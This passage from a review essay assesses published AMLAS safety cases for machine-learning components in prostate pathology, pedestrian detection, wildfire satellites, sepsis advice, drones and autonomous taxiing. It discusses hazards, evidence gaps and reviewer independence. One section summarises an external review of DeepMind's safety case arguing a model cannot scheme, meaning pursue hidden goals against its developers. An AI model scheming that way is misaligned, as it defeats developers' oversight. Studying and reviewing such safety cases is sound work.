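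Jia and colleagues describe three patients for whom the software made mistakes. For the first, it flagged a harmless, inflamed slide as cancer. For the second, it correctly flagged a slide but marked a harmless spot as the most suspicious. The tissue map included the real tumour, 0.6 mm long, and some harmless tissue. For the third, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7. All three patients had cancer, so none of these errors changed whether a patient was diagnosed with it. The cases show that the hazards occur, but not how often.

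### How an incomplete tissue map became a hazard

The tissue map fogs out supposedly harmless areas, so it can hide part of a tumour even on a slide the software has correctly classified as suspicious, for example when the tissue sample is fragmented. The software also uses the map to calculate the tumour's length and percentage, so an incomplete map can make a cancer look smaller than it is. Doctors use the amount of tumour to help decide whether a patient can safely be monitored instead of treated.

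A test that checks only whether the software labels slides correctly would count such a slide as a success. Paterson and colleagues give this hazard as an example of why the team returned to the hazard analysis behind stage 1. Jia and colleagues describe a smaller change, in which the hospital study divided an existing general entry in the developer's hazard log, for false measurement or grading of cancer, into four more specific hazards. None of their three patients had an incomplete map, so the published evidence for this hazard comes from the analysis of the workflow.

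The developer could probably have identified the risk of an incomplete map earlier, by considering it in a review of new features. The map was new in the version sold in Britain and Europe and was not in the version approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The risk of matching results to the wrong patient is a better example of a problem that only deployment could reveal, because it came from one hospital's decision to remove patients' identities.

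In AMLAS, a new hazard should lead to new requirements, data and tests. A requirement might be that the map cover at least 95% of the tumour's area. To test this, the team would need slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours, but the developer trained the detection model only with labels for whether each slide contained cancer. Jia and colleagues set no such requirement. Their controls for an incomplete map are the developer's testing, training for pathologists, and instructions that pathologists make the final decision.

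The severity ratings are worth rechecking, particularly for a map that shows only harmless tissue. In an earlier study without the map, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis from cancer to harmless after the software marked the wrong spot. Jia and colleagues now rate a wrongly marked spot as negligible, partly because the map shows the other suspicious areas. If the map is wrong too, a pathologist could again miss the cancer. On their own scale, the severity would then be significant and the risk moderate.

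### The hospital's safety argument

The safety case's top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the suite. Four claims support it, covering missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong results and delays. Each of the four rests on claims that particular controls deal with particular causes. One of these, that a unique link from each patient's record prevents mismatched results, supports the claims about both missed cancers and false alarms.

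One branch of the argument covers all five hazards involving a partly wrong result, so the incomplete map has no separate claim. The lowest claims still lack evidence, and giving the map its own claim would make it easier to see whether that evidence is ever provided.

The wider trial covered more than 1,000 men. According to the University of Oxford, the software picked out suspicious areas that were hard to spot and led pathologists to amend some grades. In a few cases, this changed the treatment options doctors offered. Some centres reported results faster, potentially by a day. These benefits help justify the moderate risks, but the announcement does not say how often each of the eight hazards occurred.

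It also reports that pathologists ordered fewer extra stains, which saves time and money. But the safety case lists this staining as one of the controls against missed cancers and false alarms. If pathologists skipped some stains because they trusted the software, and not because the stains were unnecessary, the hospital has weakened that control. An audit of cases in which the software's result replaced a stain could help show whether this happened.

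### Monitoring after release

Paterson and colleagues list monitoring throughout a system's life as an open question for AMLAS and cite monitors for taxiing aircraft as an example of checks during operation. The four medical, road and satellite systems address different parts of this problem.

| System | Checks during use | Later checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Anomaly detector and hand-written rules | Error log from testing only | Nightfall and fog |
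| Wildfire alerts | Fire services may compare alerts with local reports | Planned comparison with other fire data | Missed fires |
| AI Clinician | Doctor's judgement | None specified in the AMLAS study | Alertness when unsafe advice is rare |
| Paige Prostate Suite | Pathologist's judgement; warnings when processing fails | Proposed audits of software and pathologists | Mistakes that both make |

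A hospital could also use the AI Clinician's four hazardous scenarios for monitoring, by recording every recommendation that falls into one of them and whether the doctor followed it. Within a few months, these records would give a better estimate of the danger than the simulation can.

Jia and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They want hospitals to watch for changes in the incoming slides, count each type of hazard, and record the software's result, the pathologist's decision and the reason for any disagreement. Regular reviews would then update the hazard log, the training and, if necessary, the software. They worry that pathologists will gradually trust the software too much. Pathologists have to click to see the results, but they can do so before reaching their own decision. Recording a provisional diagnosis before the click would make the check more independent, though it would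 add some work.

Comparing the software with pathologists also can't reveal a cancer that both missed, because the records would show agreement. To find those cases, a hospital would need to have a second pathologist review a random sample of the slides that the software and the first pathologist judged harmless, or follow the patients long enough to learn who had cancer.

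## Unmanned aircraft functions

No published case study appears to apply AMLAS, even in part, to a learned component of an unmanned aircraft. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists three worked examples (the wildfire satellite, SMIRK and the AI Clinician), and the satellite is the only aerospace application that Paterson and colleagues cite. Imrie and colleagues trained a wheeled vehicle rather than an aircraft. The gap covers detect-and-avoid, landing-site selection, visual navigation, search and rescue, and airframe inspection. Drone researchers, several of them at York, have published hazard analyses, simulations and monitors that could contribute to an AMLAS safety case.

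The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS among four sources that developers of certified military aircraft can consider, and describes the same guidance as relevant to uncrewed aircraft outside that certification process. It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, which suits AMLAS, and suggests conventional safety monitors to limit what the whole system can do. This guidance does not show that anyone has used AMLAS on an aircraft.

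### A mine drone that has to fly home

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that a human pilot flies into newly blasted tunnels. If the drone loses contact with the pilot, it has to return by itself. It can't land where it is, because its battery could ignite methane or coal dust and nobody could safely fetch it.

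The team identified four hazards and concentrated on one, flying into a surface or a stationary object. Two of the resulting requirements forbid staff from adding or moving objects during a flight. The others require the drone to use ceiling markers to find its position and to steer around obstacles. If it can't calculate a route, it must hover at the nearest marker and eventually land.

This resembles stage 1 of AMLAS, but the return function involves no machine learning. It records the pilot's commands and reverses them, so the drone retraces a path that was clear on the way in. But small errors add up. The main corridor measures 30–35 by 10–15 feet. Even across the wider dimension, a drone starting in the middle with a steady heading error of 3 degrees would hit the wall within about 100 m. The drone drifted in simulation, which further supported using the markers.

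A later version might use a neural network to read the markers or detect obstacles, and AMLAS would then apply to that network. The team would first need more precise requirements, because "Detect and adapt course to objects in path" does not specify how far away the drone must detect an object or how often it may fail. The team would also need evidence beyond simulation and simple test flights, because its test space lacked the mine's harsh conditions.

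Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues (2024), in *ASUMI*, say that the project followed SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems in complex environments. One of them, Richard Hawkins, also led the writing of the AMLAS guidance. SACE was the sensible choice, since stages 2 to 5 of AMLAS do not apply to a function with no learned model. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, later developed a way to generate varied test cases for a mine drone and detect safety violations as it flies. Such tests could serve as evidence in stage 5 or 6 once a team had requirements for a learned component.

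### Landing sites and airframe inspection

*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) combines neural networks with logical rules to choose where a drone should land. It chose a site in all 72 simulated scenarios, and 61 of those sites (85%) were inside the zone that people had marked as safe. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 91%.

A competing method, SegOpticalFlow, chose a site in only 63 scenarios, and 53 of its choices were safe. *NEUROSYMLAND* made more safe choices, but it also made 11 unsafe ones, compared with 10 for SegOpticalFlow. Its median margin from obstacles was also smaller, at 120 pixels compared with 159. Which method is safer depends on what happens when no site is chosen. A drone with plenty of battery left can look elsewhere, but one with a nearly empty battery may come down somewhere worse.

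An AMLAS team would have to settle that question in stage 1, before comparing scores. It would also need the margin in metres, since the same number of pixels covers more ground from a greater height. The researchers did measure speed and resource use on small onboard computers, which is useful evidence for stage 6.

Airframe inspection can involve several drones at once. According to the University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)*, the risks include failures of individual drones, unreliable communication, interference in a confined space and drones with inconsistent information about the situation. The project aimed to develop a systematic assessment of a team's robustness. AMLAS could cover a network that detects damage in one drone's images, but drones that detect damage well could still collide, so the argument about the team would need a method such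 as SACE.

### Estimating an aircraft's position on the runway

Some of the most detailed evidence on a learned component for an unmanned aircraft comes from outside AMLAS and concerns an aircraft on the ground. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an aircraft that taxis without a pilot. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a neural network with about 100 layers estimates two quantities from each image:

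- cross-track error, the sideways distance between the aircraft's nose wheel and the centreline
- heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's

A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same kind of loop in an experimental Boeing system that uses a network called TaxiNet. The network's estimate affects the steering, the steering moves the aircraft, and the movement changes the next image. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline, it therefore hides the deviation and prevents the controller from correcting it.

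The main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 2 m of the centreline. This makes it less likely to run off the side of the runway, which is the safety concern. The system's supplier drew the performance objectives from professional pilots.

### Calculating confidence during taxiing

While the aircraft moves, nobody knows its true cross-track error. Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability that it is below 2 m:

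assurance = Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

They divide the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of them within the 2 m limits, and estimate the probability that the aircraft is in each. If the two outer strips have probabilities of 4% and 1%, the assurance is 95%.

The estimate comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model of how uncertain quantities influence each other over time. It combines the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, the neural network's two estimates and the current image. A separate set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, converts the image into probabilities for the nine strips. The model also includes a check for images unlike the training data and relies less on any image the check detects.

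The model can also forecast the aircraft's position six steps ahead, at 0.33 seconds a step. Asaadi and colleagues chose this period of about two seconds because the aircraft would take that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. Without new images, the forecasts should become less certain with each step.

The claim of safe taxiing fails when the model gives at least a 30% probability that the aircraft is beyond 2 m. The system then combines the assurance value with a simple estimate of the risk of leaving the runway and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. A display also shows the assurance to a safety crew.

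Asaadi and colleagues chose the 30% threshold with the company's engineers to balance the risk of an overrun against stopping too often. If the probabilities are accurate and each decision is considered on its own, this threshold treats a missed violation as only about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That low ratio may be reasonable because crossing the 2 m line is not yet an accident and the system soon gets another chance to react. An assessor would still want to see the overrun rate that the threshold produces.

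### Results in the simulator

The researchers tested the assurance measure in a commercial flight simulator, using two versions of the neural network trained in different conditions. The table compares the neural network's own position estimate with the assurance measure as ways of detecting that the aircraft was beyond the 2 m limit. A false alarm is a detection when the aircraft was within the limit.

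| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations detected: network | Violations detected: measure | False alarms: network | False alarms: measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
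| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row gives the strongest reason for a separate check, because the network detected almost no violations under cloud, which was absent from its training. The last row is more worrying, because the network had trained on clear mornings and still missed 80% of violations on one. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that its estimates may have been biased in these conditions. The measure did much better but still missed a fifth of the violations.

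The researchers acknowledge that their validation was "not exhaustive", and they publish rates without the number of violations behind them. That number matters because a perfect score on 20 violations would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The assurance model is also partly trained on images from the same simulated environments as the neural network, so the two could fail in the same situations. A safety case that relied on the decision trees would need evidence about their data, training and testing too, and AMLAS could provide the structure for that argument.

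### Updating the risk between missions

A run-time measure covers one journey. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use records from many journeys to check whether the original safety case still holds. They are concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and don't notice that the risk has grown because no accident follows.

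The example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility. Several barriers can keep an initial problem, such as obscured runway markings, from leading to an overrun. They include emergency braking and switching off the learned perception when it is no longer reliable. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that the perception barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, a success rate of 75%. Operators then delay the switch-off so that aircraft clear the runway faster, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Adding the new results to the old gives:

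(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

The example also raises the estimated frequency of obscured markings. Together, the two changes increase the probability of an overrun by 49%, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the same official category. If operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure. That violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

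Pooling the results this way probably understates the first change. The 32 earlier tests were done before operators altered the barrier, and the altered barrier succeeded in only 60% of its trials. Ten trials are too few to be sure of that figure, but the earlier tests shouldn't count at full weight.

Small samples also make the warning limit unreliable. Denney and Pai allow two failures in 10 operations, but a barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit in nearly half of all such samples.

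The paper sets an overall target of at most one overrun in a million taxi operations. Assuming that a tenth of operations take place in the example's conditions, it sets a limit of one overrun in 100,000 of those. Overruns at that rate would use up the whole target, leaving no room for any in the other nine-tenths of operations. The example's starting risk of 1.6 in 100,000 exceeds even this limit, although the paper assumes that this risk meets the target. A real safety case would have to divide the permitted risk among all operating conditions.

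### Support for AMLAS's deployment claim

In the 2025 version of AMLAS, the top claim of stage 6 is that the system's safety requirements still hold once the component is in place. Paterson and colleagues support it with three claims:

1. Differences between the expected and actual hardware or software do no harm.
2. Integration tests show that the deployment is sufficient.
3. A process throughout the system's life acceptably manages any violation of the deployment assumptions.

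The taxiing work mainly supports the third. The check for unfamiliar images tests an assumption about the inputs, the assurance measure can trigger a response during a journey, and the records between journeys show whether the barriers still work.

Even this claim is only partly supported. The simulator results show how often the measure detects a violation, but managing a violation also means keeping the aircraft on the runway, and Asaadi and colleagues left the details of that response to a later article. The aircraft could have little time to respond. If the two-second margin applied at 25 knots, it would travel about 26 m before leaving the runway. To stop within that distance, it would have to brake at 3.2 m/s² immediately, or at 4.3 m/s² after a half-second delay, which could be difficult on a wet surface.

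The simulator results provide little evidence about the first claim because they do not compare the aircraft's hardware with the hardware used in development. They also cannot replace the earlier stages of AMLAS. The company trained the neural networks, and Asaadi and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not have argued that those data were relevant, complete, balanced or accurate.

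### What flight adds

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop when assurance falls, but an aircraft in flight has no fallback as simple. A multirotor drone can hover only while its battery lasts, which for the mine drone is at most about 15 minutes. In *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos (2024) link a battery monitor to the safety case to show how a loss of confidence affects the argument. An AMLAS argument for a flying drone would need similar evidence for its fallback, including how much battery the manoeuvre needs and where the drone can safely land.

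*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a drone that searches for fires, approaches them and tries to put them out under human supervision. Its hazards include misidentifying the source of a fire, navigating unsafely and failing to extinguish the fire. A false detection could send the drone to the wrong place, possibly near people, before its supervisor noticed. The wildfire satellite might also misidentify the source of a fire, but its learned component does not steer anything, and people decide how to respond to its alerts.

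Aircraft may also need approval from an aviation regulator. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude learned components from the two highest design assurance levels, which apply where failures would be most serious. Its early guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects, such as an early one involving a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. The FAA considers unmanned aircraft a good way to gain experience because some of their operations carry less risk.

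EASA's rules could also make stage 1 of AMLAS harder. In that stage, a team can set lower requirements for a component if other safeguards would catch its mistakes, but EASA does not lower a component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. A drone developer might therefore justify a modest detection target under AMLAS and still have to meet the full rigour of the component's assigned assurance level.

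## What the arguments assumed and who checked them

Every AMLAS argument starts from safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. York's template records this as assumption A1.1, next to the top claim. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues explain that these requirements come from the system's safety process, so the evidence for them belongs in a safety case for the whole system. Neither the SMIRK team nor the wildfire team has published such a safety case.

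### What supports the requirements

Borg and colleagues support the assumption with their hazard workshop, which included every organisation on the author list. They followed the approach of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. The standard rates hazards by severity, controllability and exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises). The SMIRK paper gives only the severity and controllability ratings, so readers can't use the standard's method to work out how strict the requirements should be.

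One rating is also a poor match for the operating domain. The workshop concluded that ghost braking can kill. On an ordinary road, another vehicle could hit the braking car from behind, but SMIRK's road has no other traffic. Only the people in the car are at risk, and hard braking on an empty road rarely kills anyone. The participants may have been thinking of an ordinary road. That would make the rating too cautious, but it suggests that nobody compared the hazards closely with the operating domain.

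A weak top-level requirement can also undermine good work at lower levels. SMIRK only had to start braking, so it passed a test in which it hit a pedestrian at almost full speed, a problem that better evidence about the detector would not fix.

Readers can check less in the wildfire paper. Hawkins and colleagues state the assumption and refer to an overall safety case "not shown here". It is unclear how much of that case exists. The satellites are still a design. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page, Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect calls the wildfire mission "simulated".

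Readers can still partly reconstruct where the requirements came from. The 2021 guidance lists the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts and users as sources for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The wildfire team used NASA's FIRMS service as the basis for its limits on missed fires and false alerts. The three-hour limit may also come from FIRMS, which has a three-hour lead time. The team's limit is much stricter, though, because it runs from the start of the fire, while the FIRMS lead time runs from when a satellite observes the fire.

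The 200 m location limit is also stricter than FIRMS, which locates fires to within 375 m or 1 km, depending on the instrument. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that 200 m is close enough for a fire crew. A fire service could have judged this, but the paper doesn't mention one reviewing the list.

It is reasonable to divide the work between a component's safety case and a system's, since one document can't cover everything, but each published case covers only one of the two. Jia and colleagues analysed the hazards of the prostate cancer system across a hospital's whole workflow, but their safety case has no evidence about how the company trained the models. The safety cases for SMIRK and the wildfire system contain detailed evidence about the component but little about the system's hazards.

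### How much confidence the evidence deserves

A test report can support a claim that a model finds 95% of fires, but how far to trust the report depends on matters such as how varied the images were and who labelled them. In Goal Structuring Notation, a black square called an assurance claim point marks a place where this trust needs its own argument. AMLAS puts these squares where the claim that a model meets its requirements refers to the data and to the model.

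The wildfire team wrote an argument for each:

- The data argument claims that the ten data requirements are good enough and that the data meet them. The evidence for the first claim is a short written reason for each requirement. The evidence for the second is the team's own evaluation of the data.
- The learning argument claims that the team developed the model well enough, given the limits of the satellite. The evidence is the internal test results and a log of design decisions.

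Both arguments reuse material that stages 3 and 4 already produce. They are a useful record of careful work, but they include no estimate of how much doubt remains. Some of the stated reasons are nearly circular. For example, the reason given for requiring correct labels is that the data would otherwise be incorrect. A fuller confidence argument would include an estimate of how much the uncorrected labels might have inflated the test scores.

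In the wildfire argument, the team also claims that the model meets its safety requirements on the independently collected images. The verification results the team cites contradict this claim, because every urban image failed. Recording cities as a limitation doesn't remove the contradiction unless the team also changes the requirement or the claim.

Hawkins and colleagues came closest to measuring their uncertainty in the simulated satellite test, where they counted errors in three ways. But they don't argue for using one count over the others, even though the choice affects whether the system passes.

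SMIRK's safety case contains even less about confidence. Borg and colleagues end the argument for each stage with a box that lists the relevant artefacts, and in the first box they describe the whole set as the safety case. The verification box leaves out the verification results, although the text beside it cites them.

The paper discusses its limits at length, but in a separate section on research quality. That section acknowledges, for instance, that the study did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car. Attaching each limit to the claim it weakens would have made the argument easier to judge.

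SMIRK's deployment argument has a larger gap, because it contains no evidence about how often drivers would react in time when the system misses a pedestrian. The anomaly detector is the evidence for the claim that the system responds acceptably when the component makes an error. The response is not to brake and to leave the driver in control. That works for ghost braking but not for the missed pedestrians in SMIRK's error log, for whom the driver is the only safeguard left.

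Festor and colleagues handled uncertainty more directly, although they drew no argument diagram. Their table of hazardous sepsis treatments lists "Caveats or uncertainties" in a column beside the safety evidence. Other teams could easily copy this format. But the caveats mostly concern how the team defined each hazard, and they omit the more serious problem that the counts of unsafe recommendations came from the training data.

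### Who reviewed each case

| System | Review or testing within the project | Outside review | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Partners inspected the requirements; Infotiv tested the model | Journal referees | None reported |
| Wildfire alerts | People outside the development team collected the verification images | Journal referees | None reported |
| AI Clinician | Clinicians refined the hazardous scenarios | Journal referees | None reported |
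| Paige Prostate Suite | Clinical, machine learning and safety staff rated the hazards | Journal referees | Approved the product, not the hospital's safety case |

SMIRK went through the most layers of review. The reviewers in the two formal inspections, one of the requirements and one of the data specification, all worked in automotive research and development, but they all came from the authors' organisations. At the end of system testing, the paper's first three authors met online and decided that the component had passed the tests of its two main requirements. One of them worked for Semcon, which had led the model's development.

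The team also invited the developers of AMLAS to give an interactive workshop, to make sure the team was applying the method properly. The workshop was training rather than a review of the finished case, and it does little to reduce SMIRK's independence from York.

Borg and colleagues also treated the journal's peer review of their paper as a review of the safety case. Referees are a weak substitute for a safety assessor because they mainly judge whether research is new and sound, and few would have time to work through 185 GB of images. The two conflicting limits on SMIRK's repeated misses remained after both the independent testing and the journal's review. The wildfire paper's referees likewise let the team describe almost twice the permitted number of false alerts as marginally over the limit.

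York was much more involved in the other cases. Two of the four wildfire authors helped write AMLAS, and the York programme that produced AMLAS funded the work. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, who also helped write AMLAS, co-wrote both medical studies, the AI Clinician paper with that system's developers and the prostate cancer study with Paige staff.

This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and it is hard to avoid because a safety case needs people who know the system and the method. But nobody in these projects was assigned to look for reasons to reject the case.

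*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of outside review, though for a very different system. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case.

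The reviewers found that the top claim was too vague and that the case had too little evidence of how hazards had been assessed and requirements derived. It also contained unresolved "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Because of these problems, the reviewers could not judge the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved. They wanted evidence about the organisation and its processes as well as the product.

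Reviewers taking a similar approach to the wildfire case would probably point out the missing hazard assessment and treat the urban failures as a defeater. The DeepMind reviewers applied the standards for deciding whether to deploy a system. Those standards would be too strict for a simulator-only system like SMIRK but appropriate for the wildfire satellites before launch.

### The cost of covering one pedestrian

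The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component assumed at most one pedestrian on the road, but it still required 34 artefacts and 5,028 scripted scenarios, and the paper presenting it is more than 70 pages long. The two-year project built on a collaboration that began in 2016. Borg and colleagues don't report their working hours, so another team can't use their experience to estimate a budget.

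Extending the operating domain could require far more test data. Each human figure follows 616 scripts, so if SMIRK had to handle two pedestrians at once, covering every combination for a single pair of figures would take 616 × 616, or about 379,000 scenarios. At the current average size per scenario, that would produce about 14 TB of data. In practice, a team would test only a sample and would have to argue that the sample was good enough.

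Using SMIRK in a real car would take more work. It is written in Python, which Borg and colleagues consider less than ideal for safety-critical software. Engineers would probably rewrite it in a language such as C, following the industry's MISRA guidelines, and would then have to repeat many of the tests.

### Liability and data hosting

SMIRK's industrial partners were "highly reluctant" to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, even though the system runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can halt a research project. They removed most of the information about which partner had done what and added disclaimers stating that users accept all responsibility. They admit that this compromise threatens the validity of their work.

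It also makes the review harder to judge, because readers can't tell from the published record whether the people who inspected a requirement had also written it. A company with a product on the road would have even more to lose by publishing its weaknesses, which may help explain why the complete public cases come from research projects.

SMIRK's three data sets are AMLAS artefacts, so the safety case would lose part of its evidence if they disappeared. The team could not keep the 185 GB of data with the code on GitHub, which recommends less than 5 GB per project. No partner volunteered to host the data long term, because someone has to pay for storage, backups and bandwidth after the research money runs out. After slow negotiations, AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, agreed to host it.

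The wildfire team offers its data on reasonable request. This takes less work than publishing it, but outsiders who want to check the results depend on the team to reply.

### What the teams gained

Borg and colleagues report that AMLAS worked well alongside SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality, ISO 21448), a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but isn't good enough. The standard was still a draft during the project.

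A team using SOTIF writes requirements, analyses the risks and identifies conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. If a risk is too high, the team changes the function. The team then tests known hazardous scenarios and searches for others. It adds any it finds to the known list and estimates how likely it is that more remain.

SMIRK's developers used SOTIF to stay focused on the sensors, software and brakes as a whole, and AMLAS to determine what evidence they needed about the trained models. In both processes, teams repeat steps as they learn more, so the two were easy to combine. SOTIF also includes the risk analysis that AMLAS assumes has been done, so combining them partly supports assumption A1.1.

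SMIRK is a better demonstration of testing known scenarios than of finding unknown ones. Its tests mostly cover fixed combinations of speeds, angles and distances. Borg and colleagues had already used search algorithms on other driving software to look for scenarios likely to cause a collision, but they left doing this with SMIRK for future work.

The industrial partners also valued being able to start AMLAS and SOTIF after building prototypes. Borg and colleagues agree with the common warning that safety can rarely be added to a finished complex system, but they found that early prototypes sped up the safety work. This is useful in practice because many companies will have a working model before they hear of AMLAS. But developers who know what a prototype can do may choose requirements they expect it to meet. An assessor should therefore ask whether the team would have accepted the same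 target if the prototype had failed it.

Ireland reports a different benefit, which is that AMLAS helped Craft Prospect understand how to deploy and assure machine learning on small satellites. Festor and colleagues hope their study will serve as a blueprint for other medical systems and inform regulators. These hopes and impressions are reasonable, but neither team measured whether AMLAS made its system safer than another method would have.

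### York's reply and outside criticism

Paterson and colleagues agree that AMLAS is not enough by itself and "has to be combined" with guidance on the wider system, for which they suggest ISO 21448 or York's SACE. They consider the link from system hazards to ML requirements a strength of AMLAS. They see the weakness in machine learning practice more generally, where people ask whether a technology is safe without considering the system around it. In healthcare, people often haven't defined where one system or service ends and another begins.

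This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't solve the problem in the published cases. Even the wildfire team, which included two of the people who created AMLAS, left the system-level argument out of its paper, so readers have no complete public example of how the two levels connect.

Other work from York moves in this direction. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, criticise safety assurance that focuses on technical criteria such as overall performance. Their example is an autonomous ship, which also depends on ports and other maritime services. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a whole-system argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. Such an argument could provide the upper level that the wildfire and SMIRK cases lack.

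Paterson and colleagues list three unresolved issues: precise metrics, monitoring throughout a system's life, and how to justify the four data qualities from a safety perspective. The last affects confidence because the wildfire team can argue that its data meet ten requirements, but still has to show that meeting them makes dangerous errors less likely. The list does not include independent review or cost. Paterson and colleagues say they are running further case studies to find out how feasible AMLAS is, whether it produces a clear safety case and how well that case fits into a wider one.

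There are still few independent evaluations. The researchers who criticised AMLAS in the 2025 framework for self-driving vehicles were proposing an alternative. People from York and from both of the companies studied helped write the 2022 NHS review.

The SMIRK study, which Paterson and colleagues welcome as impartial, contains little criticism of AMLAS. Most of its published lessons concern simulated data, detection metrics, model selection and working with industry. In a more informative test, two teams would work on the same component, one using AMLAS and the other using its normal process, and an independent assessor would compare the hazards and faults each team found.
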